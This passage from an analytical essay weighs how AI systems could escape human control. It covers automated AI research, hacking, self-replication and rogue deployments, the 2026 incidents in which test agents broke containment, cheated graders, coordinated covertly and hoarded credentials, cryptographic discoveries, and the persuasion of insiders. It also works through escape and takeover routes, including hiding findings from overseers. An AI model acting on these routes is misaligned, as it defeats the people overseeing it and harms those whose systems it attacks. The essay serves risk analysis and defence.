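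The lag might also pass without outsiders noticing. Research happens inside a few companies, which use their strongest models for months before releasing them or never release them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The steady acceleration is visible only when the data include Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders cannot see what is happening inside the labs. By comparison, the victims of a hacking campaign usually find out eventually.

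Sotala argued that an AI system's position can substitute for skill, and an automated researcher may have access to the code that trains its successors, the data they learn from and the tools that monitor them. It could shape the next model's goals without breaking into anything, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. But it would need some skill at deception as well as research, to hide what it was doing from its overseers. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 had ordinary access to part of it and went beyond that access by hacking.

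The objection therefore shows that research skill is not enough by itself, but it is weaker against the claim that research skill determines when the other abilities arrive. The importance of that claim depends on how far they lag behind research skill, which depends on r and on computing power. If r is well above 1 and there are few bottlenecks, the other abilities could arrive together, before anyone had time to respond to the first. If r is 0.7 or chips for experiments are scarce, they would arrive one at a time, and the first dangerous one would be a better candidate than research skill.

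### Where people could intervene

Until an AI system escapes or gains resources of its own, automated research depends on very large amounts of computing power that a company controls and can switch off, a weakness the other candidates mostly lack. OpenAI used this control on 20 July, when it shut down a service that its training runs relied on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company says it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring.

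The effects of the August security measures show how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by a further 59.2 per cent, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. The restriction still had value because it reduced use of the model that worried the company. However, total research activity barely changed, so a restriction meant to slow an intelligence explosion would have to cover computing power across the whole company, and probably across its competitors too.

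Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on capability and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One measure he suggested is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in response and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He also described drawbacks to using loss as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at AI research.

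Anthropic proposes tracking how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would address the feedback more directly, especially if outside evaluators could check them. They would give regulators and rival companies a better chance of noticing the process while the people in charge could still turn the systems off, though they would not stop it.

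## Offensive cyber ability

An AI system could reach most of what it needs to act independently through a computer network. Banks keep their accounts on networked computers, cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, and utilities run power grids and water supplies with software. A system good enough at breaking into computers could start acting independently without a body, a factory or many human allies. This is the main reason some researchers expect hacking to be the decisive capability.

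Another reason is timing, since hacking is mostly a software skill and AI has advanced fastest in software. This is partly because a computer can automatically check whether a program works, which gives developers plenty of graded practice for their models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, going beyond its preliminary August finding, well before the company's target date for an automated AI researcher. Only trusted testers would initially get access to the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

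People who say hacking could lead to loss of control may mean that an AI system could use it to keep running outside its developer's control, to obtain money and computing power, or to coerce a society by threatening its infrastructure. The evidence for these claims differs a lot, and an AI that did any one of them would still be some way from lasting power over people.

### Copies that nobody controls

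Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to create and maintain running copies of itself without human help. An AI that could do this might keep running after its developer decided to switch it off. METR described a version of this threat in 2024, calling it rogue replication, but gave it lower priority than some other threats.

*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports one route to loss of control described by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In his scenario, an AI gets itself running on a cloud provider's hardware, either by paying for it or by running unnoticed on hardware that someone else is paying for. Its developer can then no longer shut it down, and it can spread by hacking more machines or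 finding more money.

Whether such a population grows depends on how fast defenders remove copies as well as how fast the AI makes them. If each copy starts an average of 1.2 new ones before someone shuts it down, a thousand copies would become about 6,200 after ten generations. If the average were 0.8, they would dwindle to about 107. A modest improvement in detection could therefore make the population shrink instead of grow, at least while the AI's skill stays the same.

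There are good reasons to give replication a lower priority. Many ordinary people can rent servers and keep them running, so being able to do this would not be enough for an AI to defeat anyone. Large models are also hard to hide. One copy of a model with five terabytes of weights would need at least eight standard servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. And an escaped model would fall behind as companies trained better ones with far more computing power. This last argument is weaker if the escaped model is good at AI research, because it could use its copies to improve itself.

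Replication may be more useful as a warning sign. An AI system that cannot pay for a server or keep itself running is unlikely to last long as an independent opponent, whatever else it can do.

The most thorough public test of self-replication is *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's AI Security Institute. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, getting copies running on new machines, and keeping them running without coming back under human control. It tests these with 20 families of tasks, mostly using simulated versions of outside services. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, but in only nine on the hardest variants.

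Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They had more trouble getting past realistic protections on weights and setting up lasting copies. Every model failed the identity check, which required a convincing photograph of a person with a matching identity document. AISI expected this result to improve substantially because image generation had advanced since the test. Bengio and colleagues still listed identity checks as an obstacle in February 2026.

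The tests measure each stage separately, so an agent that succeeds at each one may still fail to complete them all in a single attempt. An agent with a 50 per cent chance at each of the four stages would complete all four only about 6 per cent of the time. But over a hundred independent attempts, it would have a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The danger from an unreliable agent therefore depends largely on whether its failures alert anyone.

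METR found in 2025 that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through rogue replication. A few months later, it was studying rogue deployments, which it defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment can persist inside the AI company without escaping. Its agents would not have to move terabytes of weights or pass an identity check, and the company would pay for their electricity.

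For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time but could not have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the months that followed. The companies could withdraw without outsiders knowing, and METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend. The findings are therefore more likely to be too mild than too harsh.

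The agents could turn either kind of persistence into lasting control only if they survived discovery or avoided it long enough to gain other sources of power. This would be harder for an escaped copy, because it starts with nothing. A hidden deployment inside a leading AI company might only have to wait while the company handed more of its research and security work to AI.

### The incidents of summer 2026

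In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of the largest case. After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, describes a third case. All three organisations had switched off some or all of the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, to measure what the models could do.

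| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | They broke through restrictions | A setup error left access open | Testers deliberately allowed it |
| Extent | Dozens of Hugging Face servers and some of OpenAI's own systems | 6 of 141,006 runs, affecting three organisations | 10 of 122 runs, with 19 unsanctioned actions |
| Most serious action | Taking high-level control of servers at both companies | Stealing credentials and reaching a database of real records | Trying to put malicious code into an open-source project |
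| How it came to light | A security alert on 19 July, after weeks of activity | A review in late July of runs dating back to April | A security alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began |

The OpenAI agents were working on separate tasks and should have had no contact with one another. They improvised message boards, and when OpenAI cleared one without realising its significance, agents had another running within days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports traffic of more than 70,000 messages. Investigators from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

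The agents' only goal was to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They wrongly inferred that the grading program would also check their method, and went on attacking Hugging Face for days, though this could not raise their scores. Even with so limited a goal, some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. This behaviour is close to what researchers fear from a misaligned system.

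Some security experts blame the people who ran the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI trained them to do and that the isolation was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the hack negligence. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such episodes "genie behavior", and his *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) applies the phrase to the British case, where agents also pursued an assigned goal by means nobody wanted.

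The sceptics are right that the incidents are weak evidence that AI systems have ambitions. They are less persuasive about capability, because what an agent can do does not depend on its motives. Negligence at a leading AI company is also a poor reason to feel reassured, since a future system would face the security that companies actually have.

One of Anthropic's older models continued its attack after recognising that it had reached a real system, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic found no case in which a model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The incidents are therefore better evidence that agents can break into systems than that they can replicate.

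Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six to twelve months. Other experts told the Associated Press that this was far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. One of the investigators of the OpenAI incident forecast that within about six months, agents would probably be able to set up a lasting covert deployment inside an AI company. Those agents might then bring in more capable models as the company trained them. This route looks more plausible than taking over the internet, because the agents would need to defeat only one organisation's defences and could rely on its training to make them more capable.

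### From break-ins to resources

The second claim, that hacking would give an AI system money and computing power, is easy to believe on a small scale. The summer's agents obtained other organisations' credentials and used their servers. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations using only basic methods. Two of the three hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, and the third had not yet responded.

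Getting money was harder. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model needed a phone number to register an account, tried several ways to get funds for one, and failed at all of them. It eventually found a free way to register. This is probably some evidence against the scenario in which an AI empties bank accounts, though the model was only trying to get a phone number and had no reason to accumulate money.

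Larger thefts would also be harder to keep. Owners notice when a stranger is using thousands of their chips, and banks can freeze accounts. Criminals have stolen huge sums by hacking without gaining political power. Stolen resources would matter to an AI mostly because it could use them to run more copies of itself or research a better successor. Earning money legally would avoid some of the risk of seizure.

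Hacking could get an AI its first million dollars or its first thousand chips, but it would not protect a data centre from a government that knew its location. To gain lasting control, the AI would have to use those resources to get something that people could not take back.

### Threatening infrastructure

Coercion is the most direct of the three routes. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that researchers have neglected this route because they associate loss of control with superintelligence. The paper is about autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for armed forces. States would have reason to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because they could coerce an enemy by threatening mass disruption. A small country might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates without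 human input if an attack destroys its government.

An armed drone that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent has no such limits and can copy itself to other machines. Dubber and Lazar think that states might release these agents before testing them properly, and that the danger will arrive long before superintelligence. In their scenario, a government builds the AI to attack infrastructure and gives it the means, so the AI doesn't have to acquire a dangerous position by stealth.

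This is a plausible account of how an AI could cause a catastrophe, but a less convincing one of how it could end up in charge. An agent that wrecks a power grid has at most what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage. To coerce people for long, it would have to make demands they could meet, keep the ability to do further damage, and prevent them from removing it while they complied. It would also depend on the infrastructure it was threatening, because blacking out a country would cut power to any of its own hardware there, unless it could spare those sites or run elsewhere.

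An accident in 2024 gives some idea of how much disruption is possible. A security company's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, because so many of them relied on the same few providers. The recovery is only mildly reassuring, because nobody was working against the engineers who repaired the damage, and a capable adversary might interfere with repairs.

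### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most security measures assume that the underlying cryptography works. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer confirm that a payment order or a software update comes from the right source. In 2026, AI models began finding cryptographic flaws that human experts had missed.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers hoped would become a US standard resistant to quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength would reduce a task of 2^128 steps to one of 2^64. The designers withdrew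 HAWK the next day. Nobody had yet deployed it, so no real system was at risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the companies tried to calm them.

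These results come closer than most to Bostrom's standard for a superpower, which compares an AI with the rest of civilisation rather than with one expert. The cryptographers who reviewed HAWK were a large share of the experts an AI would have to outperform in this field. But the models worked with people who chose the problem and reported the answer, and a mathematical weakness still has to be turned into a working break-in.

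Something this basic is also slow to replace. A company can fix an ordinary programming error with an update, but when the mathematics of a standard is flawed, everyone who uses it has to move to a different one. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish that move several years from now but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Even two wealthy companies that knew about the problem early will need months, and hospitals and water companies will presumably take longer.

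In this case the companies told the US government promptly. A misaligned system that made such a discovery without supervision could keep it secret, and defenders would have no failed break-in to learn from. This is an exception to the general rule that hacking leaves evidence.

### Attack and defence

So far, officials have mostly seen people using AI to do familiar things faster. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, a point the agency also made in the title of its own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The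 NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

Defenders have some advantages, since they can use the same models and can inspect and fix their own code before anyone attacks. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, with more than a thousand fixes in one month to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports on an August letter in which technology companies described a "defenders' window",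 a period in which defenders could repair weaknesses that had built up over years.

But a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where other machines are weak. Finding weaknesses faster therefore helps careful organisations more than careless ones. Horne expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because organisations had tolerated old weaknesses for so long. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

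The NCSC's finding about good practice is strong evidence about the attackers of autumn 2026, but weaker evidence about a misaligned system with far greater skill. Most of those attackers used cheap or resold models, while the strongest models were inside the companies that built them. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also deals with hostile people and organisations, and the agency thinks AI is unlikely to change their goals. By December, the NCSC was warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changed the risks for every organisation.

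In the summer incidents, good practice would have stopped Anthropic's models, which got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes. It did stop the worst attempt in the British case, where a human reviewer refused the malicious code, though AISI says that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on vigilance rather than a technical barrier. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, for which no fix existed, but better isolation and earlier attention to the warning signs might still have contained the agents.

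Giving defenders the same models works well against human criminals, but it could fail against the models themselves. If the attacker is a company's strongest unreleased system, nobody else has a model as good, and the company's best guard may be another copy of the attacker. Agents in the OpenAI incident cooperated across separate tasks, and agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the group's attacks. A weaker model that people understand better might be a safer guard, though it would miss more attacks.

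People can also disconnect machines, which works against even the most skilled hacker, provided they know which machines to disconnect and can do without them. After the summer's discoveries, the testers could stop their agents with little disruption because they were only running experiments. Disconnecting a country's banks or power grid would be far more disruptive. If a society had to give up its networks for months to regain control, that would count as loss of control under the usual definition, even if it eventually succeeded. Dubber and Lazar therefore want governments to pay for backup systems that people can operate by hand. These would not prevent a break-in, but they would make it easier to refuse an AI's demands and to switch off the machines it was using.

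## Superhuman persuasion

Most defences against a hacker depend on a person to install the fix, refuse the demand or disconnect the machine. An AI system that could reliably change that person's mind might not need to break in. People also control what an AI in a data centre lacks, and can give it money, chips, a copy of its own weights or command of soldiers. In its most extreme form, the argument for persuasion is that an AI able to persuade people needs no other power, because it can persuade them to provide whatever else it needs.

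Politics lends this some support, since a president is physically no stronger than anyone else and governs because officials, soldiers and taxpayers cooperate. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen makes a more modest case, describing influence over people as a weak link in many other threats, including the theft of model weights and loss of control. On this view, an AI might need only enough persuasive skill to get people to do what it couldn't do with its other abilities.

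Researchers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits it to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, as distinct from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also includes deception, building relationships and capturing attention. The broader meaning suits a discussion of takeover, since a misaligned AI would have little reason to limit itself to honest arguments.

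### Early arguments

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered software that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. He labelled the post speculation. He thought that progress would probably be slow, that defences would improve too, and that public reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing. But he thought even a modest decline could matter, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve problems with AI. It might therefore lose its chance to reduce the risk well before any AI took power.

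In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Barnes asked whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI systems that could plan strategically. She came to think that she had given this question too much attention, and that the bigger danger might come after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still lacked the judgement to keep persuasive technology from doing harm. She was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat or as one factor in how the world might change.

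Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an October 2023 post that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). He did not say that persuasion would be enough for a takeover, and AI could become superhuman at persuasion early without being able to take over.

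### Whom an AI would have to persuade

An AI could try to sway public opinion by arguing, in millions of conversations at once, for laws that did not restrict it or for politicians who would not switch it off. It would have to compete with political parties, newspapers and other AI systems, and keep its support for years.

For some purposes, an AI would need to persuade only a few insiders. An engineer at an AI company can approve a change to a monitoring system, and an official can delay an order to shut a system down. Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of persuading any given employee to do something forbidden. If it tries 50 employees, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. But if one refusal in ten leads to a report that ends the campaign, its chance falls to about 17 per cent. As with hacking, the chance of success depends heavily on whether someone raises the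 alarm after a failed attempt.

An AI could also make people dependent on it over months or years. Someone who consults the same system every day about work, money and relationships may stop checking its advice, and some users might come to see switching it off as losing a friend. At the extreme, people voluntarily hand over their decisions, which requires no persuasion.

The experiments mostly concern the opinions of ordinary members of the public, whom researchers can recruit by the thousands for surveys. Researchers cannot easily recruit security engineers and generals, or run a study for ten years.

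### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

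The human persuaders were skilled and had plenty of help. The researchers selected 87 skilled amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

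| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers also estimated how persuasive each human was, and none scored above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

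The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

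*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, suggests that length matters less than evidence. Telling the AI to be concise halved the length of its replies without clearly reducing their effect, whereas telling it to avoid evidence and reasoned argument made it much less persuasive. The models bring up more facts than a person can check in fifteen minutes, and neither result suggests that they exploit a hidden psychological weakness. An official with time and knowledgeable staff might therefore be harder to persuade than a survey participant.

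The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch thinks this result is easy to overstate, because decisions about fractions of a pound may have little in common with ordinary donations.

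When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 after about four and a half months, and could no longer detect any effect on their donations. The AI's remaining effect on opinion suggests that participants were not just humouring the researchers. Still, an AI that needed support for years would probably have to keep talking to its supporters.

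### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday chatbot use, where people do not normally set out to hear arguments against their views. The 3,160 participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, but had a single, openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

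Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users discuss politics.

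The covert chatbot may have failed because its disguised arguments were weak, or because people rarely discussed economic policy with it. If lack of opportunity was the main problem, an AI assistant that discussed its own permissions with a security team every day would have many more chances to persuade. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot could not covertly change an electorate's views in two months, but weaker evidence that an AI could not persuade people who work closely with it on the sensitive subject.

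The 21-point result is also a poor guide to how persuasion would work in a takeover, because the AI could argue openly for an ordinary policy position. A misaligned system could hardly argue openly for its own escape, so it would have to hide its purpose, as the less successful chatbot did.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could make people more confident. If this holds outside politics, current systems would be better at making an overseer doubt an alarm than at recruiting devoted followers. That doubt could be enough to delay a shutdown, but an AI would probably also need followers to hold power for long.

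### Costly action while others argue back

A person who helped an AI escape could lose their job or go to prison. They would have to act against their apparent interest, perhaps repeatedly, after sleeping on it and while colleagues and family urged them to stop. Neither of the two main experiments tests this. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how short conversations affected opinions that participants could change without consequence, and how they affected the use of money participants had only just received. Velez and colleagues followed people for much longer, amid the other influences of daily life, but also measured attitudes and did not ask anyone to make a sacrifice.

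*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions and donating money. But an AI's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on their behaviour, and the dense information that works so well on opinions did less to make people act. The AI's lead over debaters is therefore weak evidence of whether it could get anyone to do something difficult. The effects on petitions and donations also don't show that an AI could persuade someone to do something far more serious, such as disabling a security system.

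In most of these experiments, nobody argues for the other side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when someone does. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. A person whom an AI had talked into something dangerous would hear many such corrections if they told other people about it.

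By Bostrom's standard, an AI's persuasion is a superpower only if it can prevail over everyone who objects, even when they use all the time and institutions they have. Beating one debater at a time, with separate audiences and nobody answering back, falls far short of that.

The closest thing to a real attempt to persuade an insider came in July 2026, when a model in a UK security test tried and failed to talk a software maintainer into accepting harmful code (AISI, 2026).

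### Why sceptics expect less outside the laboratory

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than commonly assumed. They compare what they hear with what they already believe and distrust sources whose interests seem to conflict with their own. Propaganda therefore works best when it tells people what they are already inclined to accept. Costello and colleagues agree that people are not gullible, and suggest that this may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. But in their experiments the truth had no consistent advantage over falsehood, so vigilance does not reliably protect people who start out undecided.

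Political scientists have found the same difficulty in campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a set of 59 randomised experiments in which political advertising had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign adverts. This is a real improvement, but the comparison is with adverts that have little effect.

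Simon thinks it is easier to make a persuasive argument than to get someone's attention, and hardest to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign but would not make it unstoppable. Simon also describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK, in which tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that an AI could find the perfect words for each individual, at least with the personal information those models had.

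Tadepalli looked for AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of 2026 and found very little. One campaign that used chatbots to send text messages reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied. Even if each reply had shifted opinion by 13 points, as in the laboratory, average opinion among the people it texted would have moved by only about 0.2 points. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by around four points in key races.

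The reply rate is the best evidence here because it measures whether people respond at all, which paid experiments don't test. The election results are harder to interpret because adverts are not conversations, many other things affect an election, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience, but those operations used the models available in 2024.

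Linch describes a covert experiment outside the laboratory, conducted by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Accounts run by an AI changed minds more successfully than about 98 per cent of real users. The AI lied freely, in one case pretending to be a trauma counsellor. The experiment shows what a model could do in 2025 if nobody required it to be honest, although the forum's users had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to get their attention first.

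Linch nevertheless places current AI persuasion between the median human and the median professional, because its effects in the world look so small. The top human level on his scale includes Henry Kissinger's diplomacy and Bill Clinton's skill with people in person. Both men had great power, but rivals, courts and voters limited it. For persuasion alone to make loss of control possible, an AI would have to be considerably better than they were or face much weaker opposition.

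Other AI systems might also counter a persuasive AI. If every party and company has one, their efforts could largely cancel out. People may also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the US and the UK saw persuasive outreach as a threat to their freedom and as less acceptable than non-persuasive outreach. But rival systems can cancel each other out only if they are independent. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds the best models could tilt a debate by deciding which positions those models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. A misaligned model that both sides relied on could do the same.

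### Trust that an AI has earned

A common reply to the sceptics is that they imagine the wrong kind of persuader. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI would be less like the salesman people imagine, whom they have every reason to distrust, than like an adviser whose advice is usually good. People would normally benefit from believing it, and the danger would be that they failed to notice the one occasion when it was misleading them.

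This reply draws the opposite conclusion from Mercier's premise. If people judge sources by their record, they will trust an AI that has been right about a company's servers a thousand times, and careful people may trust it the most. The political experiments largely miss this effect because they pair strangers for a single conversation. Even the eight-week experiment left little time for an AI to become indispensable.

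People may also be less guarded with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants talked with an AI about questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. Opinions about exercise are easy to change, so the size of the effect may not carry over to serious decisions, but anything that discourages people from arguing back removes one of their defences.

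Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, questions whether an AI would need to work against anyone's interests. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that benefits them. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself, and could then argue for them honestly. For example, a manager might give an AI wider permissions because doing so actually saves the company money.

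Binder's argument weakens the claim that a takeover requires people to make sacrifices, at least in the early steps. It is less convincing for the last step, when someone gives up the ability to switch the AI off. Doing so rarely benefits that person, so the AI would have to deceive them or offer them something they valued more than everyone else's safety. Some people might accept such an offer, and an AI that needed only insiders' help could look for those who would.

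Estimates of how well persuasion would work against insiders still rest largely on judgement. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight experts for the research organisation FAR.AI. The experts ranked the same persuasion scenarios very differently, largely because they disagreed about how well persuasion would work in each.

Altman's prediction looks right about short conversations with strangers. The ability to keep people loyal over a long time, which could make persuasion decisive, may take longer to develop, partly because it is harder to train. A computer can check within seconds whether an attempted break-in worked, but finding out whether someone is still loyal after a year takes a year. Short-term persuasion doesn't have this delay, and in the large UK study that Simon describes, training a model specifically to persuade increased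 its persuasiveness more than making it bigger did. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts, partly because anyone with the full set and its results could use them to train a more persuasive model. A company whose users talk to the same assistant for years could eventually collect similar data about long relationships.

### Protecting the people who decide

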